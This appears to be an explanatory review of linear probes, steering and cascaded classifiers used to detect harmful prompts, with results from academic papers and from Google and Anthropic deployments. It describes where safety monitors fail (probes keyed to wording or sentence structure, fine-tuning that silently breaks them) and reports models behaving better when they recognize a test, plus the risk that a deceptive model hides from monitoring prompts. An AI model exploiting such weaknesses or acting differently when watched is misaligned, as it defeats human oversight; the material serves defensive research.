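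Accuracy fell by 15 to 99 points on other collections, according to the paper's summary. In the detailed results, it fell by 4 to 21 points on unfamiliar harmless prompts and by 56 to 99 points on unfamiliar harmful ones. One probe for Gemma-3-27B detected none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. The probes labeled most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, probably because one of the harmful training collections consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. A probe that learned to tell questions from instructions would do well in training and then miss harmful instructions.

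To test whether probes rely on such patterns, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless prompts to change their structure too. The table shows the percentage of prompts the probes classified correctly when the original prompts came from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests.

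| Model | Original prompts | Harmless content, same structure | Harmless content, new structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes flagged about three-quarters of the harmless prompts that kept the original structure, but far fewer when the structure changed. They also reacted to individual words, flagging 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions like "How to kill a Python process".

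A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was 84 to 100 percent accurate on familiar data. This shows that the collections differ in wording, but not that the probes use those differences. The rewritten prompts are stronger evidence that they do. But the training data contained no harmless prompts structured like the harmful ones, so structure and meaning predicted the label equally well. The experiment does not show how a probe would perform if its training data included such prompts.

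When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of the models answered correctly 96.5 to 100 percent of the time on the standard collections, including the two harmful collections where the probes had failed. The probes were therefore missing a distinction that the models could make.

### Testing on a dataset the probe has never seen

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on only two collections of prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 collections, with 105,000 prompts in total. The collections covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary harmless text and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page for a model to follow.

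In ordinary cross-validation, researchers split all the prompts at random into, for example, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part. Prompts from every dataset then appear in both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, they train on all the datasets except one, test on that one, and repeat for each dataset. Fomin compared the two methods for linear probes in four models.

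| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Most of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe could often get the label right just by identifying the dataset. A second classifier identified the dataset from the same Llama hidden states 89 percent of the time. But the gap was also large on datasets that mixed harmful and harmless prompts.

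Part of the gap may come from how leave-one-dataset-out AUC is calculated. A dataset with only harmful prompts has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets. Each dataset's scores came from a different probe, and if one probe gives higher scores overall than another, the pooled AUC falls even when both rank prompts well.

The probes' performance varied unpredictably across datasets and models. In Llama, they caught 91 percent of AdvBench prompts but only 43 percent of HarmBench prompts. They caught 99 percent of one set of prompt injections in Llama and none of the same set in Qwen-3.5-2B. A small neural network did worse than the linear probe in Llama, with an AUC of 0.841.

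Fomin tried seven remedies, and none closed the gap. One removed the 16 directions that best identified the source dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of prompt injections but fell by 34 on another, and it fell slightly overall. Removing random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap partly with those that identify harm.

Probes can still be useful at this level of accuracy. With a strict threshold, the Llama probe caught 53 percent of the injections hidden in outside text and flagged 3.7 percent of harmless prompts. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, caught 27 percent of those injections and flagged 3.0 percent of harmless prompts. On plain harmful requests, Llama Guard caught 97 percent and the probe caught 65 percent.

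### Adding an instruction before reading the probe

Models can classify prompts well when asked, so a probe may work better if it reads the hidden state after the model has been asked to classify the prompt. Tillman and Mossing called this prompted probing. They followed each text with a question, such as whether the text contained violence, and trained a probe on GPT-4o's hidden state at the end of the question. This worked better than an ordinary last-token probe, especially with few training examples. Probes trained on English texts also worked relatively well on other languages.

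Placing the question after the text saves computation. Suppose an operator checks a 1,000-token text for ten kinds of harm, using a 40-token question for each. If the question comes first, the model has to process the text ten times, for a total of 10,400 tokens. If the text comes first, the model processes it once and then the ten questions, for a total of 1,400 tokens.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested the idea with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation on 13 benchmarks and three models. They added a 29-token instruction after the prompt and read the probe at the instruction's last token. A model stores intermediate results as it processes text, so they then restored those results to their state before the instruction, which kept it from affecting the model's answer.

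They varied the wording of the instruction to find out which part matters. The table shows the average change in AUC points on the nine benchmarks that contain malicious prompts.

| Text added after the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Request to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify by grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
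| Classify by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Labels without content did nearly as well as real ones, and in Qwen they did slightly better. The benefit for ranking prompts therefore comes mostly from asking for a classification rather than from naming the danger. Naming the real classes did help catch more malicious prompts at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Asking Llama to classify by length made its probe worse, so the wording can still matter in ways that are hard to predict.

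David and Fomin suggest that malicious prompts from different sources lie along different directions, and that the instruction aligns those directions. In Gemma, the instruction raised the AUC of a probe trained on some sources and tested on another from 0.74 to 0.93. Qwen's AUC was already 0.96, so it had little room to improve. Llama fits this explanation less well, because its AUC was already 0.93 and it still gained the most on the benchmarks.

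Probes that pool over many tokens also improved in 110 of 120 combinations of model, probe and instruction, although the best instruction varied. A gain of up to about 4 points is useful but smaller than the gaps of 8 to 16 points Fomin measured on a different collection. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness as such.

Tillman and Mossing warn that a model trained in a way that rewards deception might treat the monitoring question in prompted probing as a cue to hide what it is doing. Ordinary probing avoids this risk because it adds no text.

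### High AUROC and low recall

Most of these results are AUROC figures. AUROC is the area under the curve on a graph of recall against the false-positive rate, and false-positive rates from 0 to 1 percent take up only a hundredth of that graph. A probe that caught no harmful prompts at rates below 1 percent and all of them above it would have an AUROC of 0.99, but it would be useless to an operator who could tolerate only half a percent of false alarms.

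In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) measured both AUROC and the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1 percent false-positive rate, using directions from 12 small models. Directions trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts had an average AUROC of 0.982 but caught only 79.7 percent of harmful prompts. Plain mean differences had nearly the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught 70.6 percent. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 and caught 30.4 percent.

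Recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate is hard to measure precisely. The test set contained 750 harmless prompts, so 1 percent is only seven or eight of them, and a few unusual prompts can shift the threshold. Small details of the data can also inflate the results. Every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so punctuation alone separated the two with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before training.

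When AUROC is already high, it can also understate a large improvement. He and colleagues started from a probe with an AUROC of 0.974, which could rise little further. By changing the pooling and training, they raised recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate by 36 percent relative to that probe.

The rarity of harmful prompts makes false alarms a bigger problem. The best probe in McKenzie and colleagues' tests caught 43 percent of high-stakes texts at a 1 percent false-positive rate, compared with 55 percent for the best language-model monitor. Suppose the probe's rates also held for harmful prompts, and that 100 of 100,000 prompts were harmful. The probe would catch 43 of them and miss 57. It would also flag 1 percent of the 99,900 harmless prompts, which is 999. Only 43 of the 1,042 flagged prompts, or about 4 percent, would be harmful. In general,

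precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)),

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and π is the share of harmful prompts. In a test set that is half harmful, as McKenzie and colleagues' were half high-stakes, the same probe has a precision of about 98 percent. For half of its flags to be correct in the example, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.04 percent.

For this reason, McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes to filter prompts before a more compute-intensive check, not to block users directly. A filter can use a looser threshold and catch more harmful prompts, but at a false-positive rate of 20 percent it would send almost 20,000 harmless prompts to the second check in the example. The false-positive rate also depends on where the prompts come from. At the same threshold of 0.5, Fomin's Llama probes flagged 0.4 percent of the harmless instructions in one held-out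 dataset and 17.4 percent of the emails in another.

### What a risk score measures

A probe's score reflects the distinction its training labels make. A worried patient's question about a medicine may have high stakes without being harmful, so McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe should flag it, but a probe for malicious requests should not. Even with the same kind of prompts, the direction depends on which tokens are used to find it. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer found that a direction obtained by pooling over the tokens was about 73 degrees from one measured at the last token, although each still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to the other's hidden states.

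Some requests sound harmless but are dangerous in the physical world, such as telling a household robot to put a metal fork in a microwave. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, studied whether models represent this danger the same way they represent openly harmful wording. They used 600 household tasks, of which 300 were safe, 113 had dangerous wording and 187 were dangerous only because of their physical effects. They used a list of 25 keywords to sort the dangerous tasks into these two groups.

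In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe for dangerous wording and a probe for physical danger had weights 76 degrees apart. High-dimensional probes can point in quite different directions just because they were trained on different examples, so Wang and colleagues also trained pairs of probes on 200 random splits of the dangerous tasks. Those pairs were 60 degrees apart on average, and none reached 76. The directions for the two kinds of danger therefore differ by more than chance would explain, but they aren't unrelated. Larger Qwen models had similar angles, but Wang and colleagues didn't run the random comparison on them.

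In four Qwen2.5 models, probes trained only on dangerous wording caught 20 to 33 percent of the physical dangers, while probes trained only on physical dangers caught 68 to 85 percent of the dangerous wording. A probe trained on both caught 79 to 82 percent of the physical dangers and at least 94 percent of the dangerous wording. It also flagged 12 to 14 percent of the safe tasks, while the narrower probes flagged none, so part of its advantage comes from a looser threshold. When the researchers reduced each hidden state to its positions along the two mean-difference directions, classification with both directions produced 148 errors on the 600 tasks, not many fewer than the 163 produced with the wording direction alone.

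A classifier based on word counts caught 70 percent of the physical dangers in these tasks, so wording was also a useful clue. Wang and colleagues therefore built a set of 10,000 instructions to place an object somewhere. Each object and each place appears in both safe and dangerous instructions, so only the combination determines the label, and word counts did no better than guessing. When the test combinations were absent from training, the probe had an AUC of 0.718. A control probe trained on labels with no physical meaning scored 0.398. The researchers chose the layer using all the combinations, including those in the test, which may make the 0.718 somewhat too high.

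On 2,000 of these instructions, the probe flagged 35 percent of the safe ones and missed 31 percent of the dangerous ones. Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, asked directly for a verdict, missed 3 to 13 percent of the dangerous instructions but flagged 71 to 89 percent of the safe ones. The hidden states thus contain some information about physical danger beyond the wording, but a probe has to be trained on labels that include physical danger to detect it.

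## Evidence from developers' own use

A probe's error rates depend on where the prompts come from. Academic researchers rarely see the prompts people send to a commercial chatbot, but its developers do. In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published an account of probes it had built for its own services.

### Cyberattack requests to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is hard because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. In one harmless kind of test prompt, for example, the user asks how attackers exploited a software flaw in a past data breach.

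Long prompts are a further difficulty. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but training probes on such prompts is slow and expensive, so the team trained most of its probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones that included a request and entire codebases. Among earlier designs, a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99 percent of the long attack prompts, and an attention probe missed 88 percent.

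An invented example shows how a long prompt can defeat an attention probe. Suppose an attack request takes up 50 tokens, each with an attention score of 8, and the rest of the prompt is harmless code whose tokens each score 0. The probe weights each token by the exponential of its score, so an attack token counts about 2,981 times as much as any other. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the request gets 99 percent of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it gets only 14 percent, so the harmless code determines most of the result.

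Taking the highest score instead of an average avoids this dilution but produces more false alarms, because a long prompt has more places where a high score can occur. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens, as an attention probe would, and then takes the highest of these averages. The table compares this probe with earlier designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the team prompted to judge each text.

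| Detector | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
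| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The new design solved most of the length problem without training on long prompts. An attention probe that was also trained on long prompts performed about as well overall, but cost 22 times as much to train. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of attacks that build up over several turns, perhaps partly because the training data contained only 41 such conversations.

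The team compared detectors using a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily. The error was 2.64 percent for the selected probe and 2.04 percent for Flash, a small difference given the wide error bars. The probe used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that Flash did.

Any such result partly reflects the developer's priorities. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks less weight in choosing the probe and its threshold, the same design flagged only 0.2 percent of ordinary coding prompts but missed 16.7 percent of short attacks, up from 8.6 percent.

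The team also generated about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. The best design performed about as well as the selected probe, and both rely on the highest values in a text instead of an average over all tokens.

Google has since put probes based on these findings into versions of Gemini that the public uses. The published error rates come from test sets, and the paper doesn't give the share of live prompts that the probes flag. The test sets included real user traffic with personal information removed, but the long prompts were synthetic.

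### How a cascade saves computation

A cascade runs a cheap detector on every prompt and a more expensive one only on the prompts that the cheap detector cannot clear. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, calculate the average cost per prompt as

total cost = cost of the cheap detector + f × cost of the expensive one,

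where f is the share of prompts passed on. They count only harmless prompts in f, because harmful ones make up a negligible share of real traffic.

Suppose the main model uses 100 units of computation to process a prompt, a probe uses 0.1 units and a separate language-model classifier uses 25. Running the classifier on 1,000 prompts uses 25,000 units. In a cascade, the probe checks all 1,000 prompts first, using 100 units, and the classifier checks only the prompts the probe passes on. If the probe passes on 55 prompts, the classifier uses 1,375 units and the total is 1,475, about a seventeenth of the computation needed without the probe. If it passes on 200, the total rises to 5,100 units. The total therefore depends mainly on how many prompts the probe passes on.

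A cascade also makes different errors from the probe alone. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 prompts are harmful, and the 55 that the probe sends to the classifier include 9 of these and 46 harmless ones. If the classifier flags 8 of the 9 and 1 of the 46, the cascade catches 8 of the 10 harmful prompts with one false alarm. Blocking all 55 would catch 9 harmful prompts, but with 46 false alarms. The classifier can't correct the probe's one miss because it never receives that prompt.

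The figures of 0.1 and 25 units are illustrations from the 2025 study, because the true values depend on confidential details of Anthropic's models. The study used models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family to compare ways of detecting requests for information about biological weapons. It measured performance mainly at false-positive rates between 0.1 and 10 percent, the range that matters most in a service.

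| Detector | Extra computation, as a share of the main model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.1% | below the smallest separate classifier (0.6%) |
| Probe, highest moving average | 0.1% | between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Main model with its last layer retrained as a classifier | 4.25% | close to a separate classifier costing 25% |

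When Cunningham, Peng and their co-workers placed either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer in front of their largest classifier, compute use fell more than tenfold with little loss in performance. At some settings, the combination did slightly better than the largest classifier alone. They attribute this to the detectors making different mistakes, so the first screens out some prompts that the largest classifier would have wrongly flagged.

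Google's cascade accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues found that such a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The version with the lowest error sent about 8 percent of prompts to Flash according to the main text, but about 3 percent according to an appendix. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

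### Constitutional Classifiers++ on live traffic

Anthropic has published measurements from real traffic for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are language models trained to detect requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other models write the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. An early version of the classifiers added 23 percent to the compute needed to run the main model and refused 0.38 percent of production traffic.

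*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts a linear probe in front of such a classifier. The probe reads hidden states from all layers of the main model and updates its score as the model writes its answer. On a fixed set of recorded jailbreaks, the probe performed worse as the team used fewer layers.

A probe that checks an answer while the model writes it is hard to train, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, and a harmful exchange can begin with many harmless sentences. If two exchanges share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe toward a score of 50 percent throughout that opening. Cunningham, Wei and their colleagues gave most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would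 not trigger a flag. Each change improved detection, and using both worked best.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

These scores are taken before the sigmoid function turns them into probabilities, so a negative score means "probably harmless". If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, which is negative even though the probe's score is positive. Using both scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, as they did in McKenzie and colleagues' tests.

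From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, scoring real exchanges without acting on the results. The probe flagged about 5.5 percent of the traffic for further checking, and the full system would have refused 0.05 percent. Blocking everything the probe flagged would have refused about 110 times as many exchanges.

The table compares this system with three earlier ones. The last column shows the number of serious failures per thousand attempts by hired testers. An attack is a serious failure if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

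| System | Computation, previous generation = 100 | Production traffic refused | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two language-model classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then language-model classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

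The saving in computation is large. If the previous generation added about 23 percent to computation, 3.5 percent of that is 0.8 percent, which is close to the increase of about 1 percent that Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports.

The drop in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 percent makes the evidence look more favorable than it is. The previous-generation system in this comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent, and the two later systems without a probe both refused less often than the system with one.

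The last column is also less precise than it looks. Testers found one serious failure of the final system in about 198,000 attempts, which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 0.028 per thousand. That range includes the results for all the other systems. Inputs adapted to a particular classifier can lower its performance, so developers have to update their safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes one such update, in which Anthropic added a new classifier to Claude Fable 5.

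Anthropic now uses the same arrangement against cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a trained language-model classifier.

Refusal rates for different safeguards are hard to compare. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that less than 5 percent of sessions triggered any safeguard. That figure covers more subjects than the 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5, and it counts sessions, which can each contain many exchanges. Anthropic had also set the Fable 5 safeguards cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests.

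### When the underlying model changes

A text classifier can guard a new model without retraining, because text has the same form whichever model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 with others guarding Claude Opus 4, and didn't expect the difference between the models to matter much. A probe may not work on a new model without retraining, because it reads hidden states, whose coordinates are specific to one model.

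How much work an update requires depends on how it changes those hidden states. In the two-number example, the probe direction is (3, 0), the harmful prompts score 9 and 15, the harmless ones score 3, and the threshold is 7.5. If further training adds 2 to the first number of every hidden state, the harmful prompts score 15 and 21, and the harmless ones score 9. The probe still scores the harmful prompts above the harmless ones, but at the old threshold it flags every prompt. Recalibration, which here means raising the threshold to 13.5, fixes this without changing the direction.

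If the update instead swaps the two numbers, no threshold helps, and the developer has to retrain the probe on hidden states from the updated model. In both cases the old probe keeps producing scores without an error message, so a developer can detect the failure only by retesting the probe on labeled prompts. *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a report by an independent researcher, describes an experiment titled "Fine-Tuning Silently Breaks Linear Safety Monitors".

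A completely new model needs a newly fitted probe or a tested way to translate the old one. After a smaller update, the old probe may still work, but the developer has to check both its ranking of prompts and its threshold.

The little that developers report fits this. Cunningham, Wei and their co-workers trained their experimental probe on Claude Sonnet 4, while the probe in the shadow deployment used hidden states from Sonnet 4.5, the model it guarded. Neither their main results nor those of Kramár and colleagues include a test of an old probe on a newer model. Anthropic reports that the cyber classifier built for Fable 5 "also applies" to Opus 5, with one change to what it permits, but does not say whether it refitted the probe.

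Retraining a probe takes fairly little compute. Google's training set had 3,175 examples, and the team stored their hidden states on disk, so it could train many probes without running Gemini again. A new model would require new hidden states but not necessarily new labels. The developer would still have to choose among the trained probes, because probes that start from different random numbers perform differently. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data. Compared with a typical version, this lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average, although for half of the designs the reduction was no more than about 0.3 points.

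Developers may also need to adjust safeguards when the model stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms. The new safeguards blocked about 85 percent fewer requests but still covered work, such as virology, that can serve both medicine and weapons.

### Steering before release and in service

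Developers also use steering to test models. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than with real users, which would make the result misleading. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's hidden states largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on behavior had so far been modest.

Researchers can use steering to check whether a model behaves better because it recognizes a test. They find directions associated with that recognition, suppress them while the model works through test scenarios, and see whether its behavior gets worse. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes such an experiment. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that suppressing these directions led to more misaligned behavior, especially cooperation with people trying to misuse the model.

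A test of this kind can produce a number for a whole model, but that number is a rate of misaligned behavior across many runs, not a score along the direction. Suppose a judge finds misaligned behavior in 20 of 1,000 scenarios run without steering, and in 50 when researchers rerun the same scenarios with the directions suppressed. Both rates, 2 and 5 percent, come from judging what the model did, as in ordinary red-teaming. The directions serve only to create the second condition. Stronger suppression or a different set of scenarios would change the 5 percent.

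The higher rate under steering suggests that the 2 percent may depend on the model recognizing the test. It does not predict the released model's rate, because that model runs without this steering. Even the first inference requires the usual control, in which researchers steer the model along random directions that cause similar side effects.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it also announced in the system card that in a narrow set of cases it would modify users' prompts and steer the model without telling them, to avoid helping others develop advanced AI models. After strong criticism, Anthropic replaced this plan within 48 hours with a visible switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 shows that an earlier edition described a different version of these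 safeguards.

The original plan would have affected about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, an online digest of the card. This is an estimate of how often Anthropic would have intervened, so it doesn't measure how well steering worked. It also combines several methods, including changes to the prompt, so it isn't evidence about steering alone.

### What developers' figures leave out

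Developers have commercial and security reasons to withhold some of their results. Anthropic published a refusal rate from live traffic but only illustrative costs for its 2025 probes. Google published detailed test errors but no refusal rate from its service. Companies may also be less inclined to describe probes they tried and abandoned, so the published cases are probably more successful than the average attempt.

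Even a complete record of flagged traffic would omit the harmful requests that nobody detected. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its safeguards refuse 500. The refusal rate is 0.05 percent whether those refusals include 90 of the harmful exchanges or only 10. To estimate how many harmful exchanges a system misses, developers have to use test prompts with known labels or have people review a sample of the unflagged traffic. When harm is this rare, a random sample of 10,000 exchanges would contain about one harmful case.

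These figures also describe a model together with its safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. A low rate of harmful answers from Fable could therefore result from the safeguards and wouldn't show how the model behaves without them.

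For this reason, Anthropic turned the safeguards off when it measured the hacking abilities of Opus 5. In one test, the model had to turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts. Nobody could estimate that success rate from the share of users' requests that a probe blocks.

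## Experiments that move directions from one model to another

Google and Anthropic have said little about whether their old probes work on newer models, but researchers have tested this on open models. The results depend on how the two models are related. When a developer trains a model further, its hidden states keep their length and much of their arrangement, so an old direction may work unchanged. Models of different sizes usually have hidden states of different lengths, and models from different developers also differ in training data and in how they split text into tokens. To move a direction between such models, researchers first fit a transfer map, a function that converts one model's hidden states into estimates of the other's.

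### Reusing a probe in a model's descendants

Developers usually train a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that follows instructions. They can also use distillation, which here means training the base model on answers from a stronger model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether a probe still works after either change.

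Tsatsos trained a probe for unsafe requests on each of four base models, then applied it unchanged to two descendants of that model. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled with 800,000 training examples. The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share the same alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. Tsatsos tested each probe only on prompt types absent from its training data.

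| Base model | AUROC in the base model | Change in the chat model | Change in the distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.006 | −0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | +0.017 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.027 | +0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.006 | +0.010 |

The AUROC never fell by more than 0.011, even though the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models and 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled ones.

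Both can be true because the mean difference can rotate without changing an old probe's scores. In the two-number example, the probe (3, 0) uses only the first number. Suppose further training adds 2 to the second number of every harmful prompt, so that (3, 1) and (5, 3) become (3, 3) and (5, 5). The mean difference changes from (3, 0) to (3, 2), a rotation of about 34 degrees, but the old probe gives every prompt the same score as before.

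Even a rotation that does affect the probe costs little AUROC. If the two groups form round clouds of equal spread, a probe at an angle θ to the new mean difference keeps a share cos θ of the separation d′ between them. At 30 degrees, that is 87 percent. The two measures are related by

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of 1.81. Keeping 87 percent of that leaves 1.57, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.87.

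In the distilled models, the old probes did better than expected from the angles. They kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, while the angles implied 82 to 86 percent, so some of the rotation was probably harmless, as in the example. Classification was also slightly easier in the descendants, where new probes had AUROCs 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the base models' probes had in the base models. This offset part of the loss.

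Tsatsos also built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts.

The probes' threshold transferred less well than their ranking of prompts. On 1,319 harmless requests from another benchmark that sound harmful, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent in the base models and 38 to 68 percent in the distilled models at the same threshold. When Tsatsos mixed these requests with toxic ones, the AUROC differed by at most 0.042 between the base and distilled models, so the old probes still ranked prompts about as well. Anyone reusing one would mainly need to reset its threshold.

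Three of the four base models belong to the Qwen2.5 series, and all four distilled models came from one recipe, so other kinds of training might damage the directions more. Tsatsos also cites a 2024 experiment at Anthropic on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. Directions for detecting the trigger worked across sleeper agents with different hidden goals if they shared a base model, but not across different base models.

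Steering may transfer less reliably than probing, even between closely related models. Liu and Sreedhar's *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* found that directions for cognitive biases, such as neglecting base rates, could control an instruction-tuned model but did not transfer well to its reasoning-distilled counterpart. The comparisons included the chat and distilled versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and Tsatsos's probe still worked on both. The two experiments used different concepts, so they don't prove that steering caused the difference.

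### How researchers fit a map

Fitting a map requires no labels for the concept. Researchers run the same texts through models A and B, record the hidden state for each text at one layer of each model, and fit

h_B ≈ M h_A + b.

Ridge regression, the usual method, chooses the matrix M and the constant b to keep both the squared errors and the entries of M small. It penalizes large entries because M has far more of them than the texts can determine, about 17 million for two models with 4,096 numbers per hidden state.

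Researchers then check the map on texts left out of the fit. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in model B's hidden states that the map predicts. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

This map converts steering vectors from A to B. Probes need a second map, fitted from B to A, for the reasons given earlier.

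### From small models to large ones

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues fitted maps between the hidden states of smaller and larger models of the same family, which share a tokenizer and training data. They trained the maps for both directions together and penalized any change in a hidden state after converting it to the other model and back.

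To measure what a conversion loses, they fed the converted hidden state into the other model's remaining layers and let that model predict the next token. Gemma-2-9B's prediction loss (lower is better) rose from 2.36 to 3.28 when it continued from converted Gemma-2-2B states. Gemma-2-2B's loss rose less, from 2.52 to 2.73, when it continued from converted Gemma-2-9B states. The smaller model's hidden states apparently lack information that the larger model uses, and a linear map can't add it.

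Chen and colleagues trained a probe on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and applied it to the 160-million-parameter version. Its average accuracy across eight classification datasets was about the same as that of a probe trained on the larger model.

Steering vectors that make the Gemma models answer in other European languages, each computed from 100 pairs of texts, gave less consistent results when moved between the two model sizes. They worked on average, but most either did about as well as the target model's own vector or had almost no effect. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Steering the models to follow general format instructions gave weaker results.

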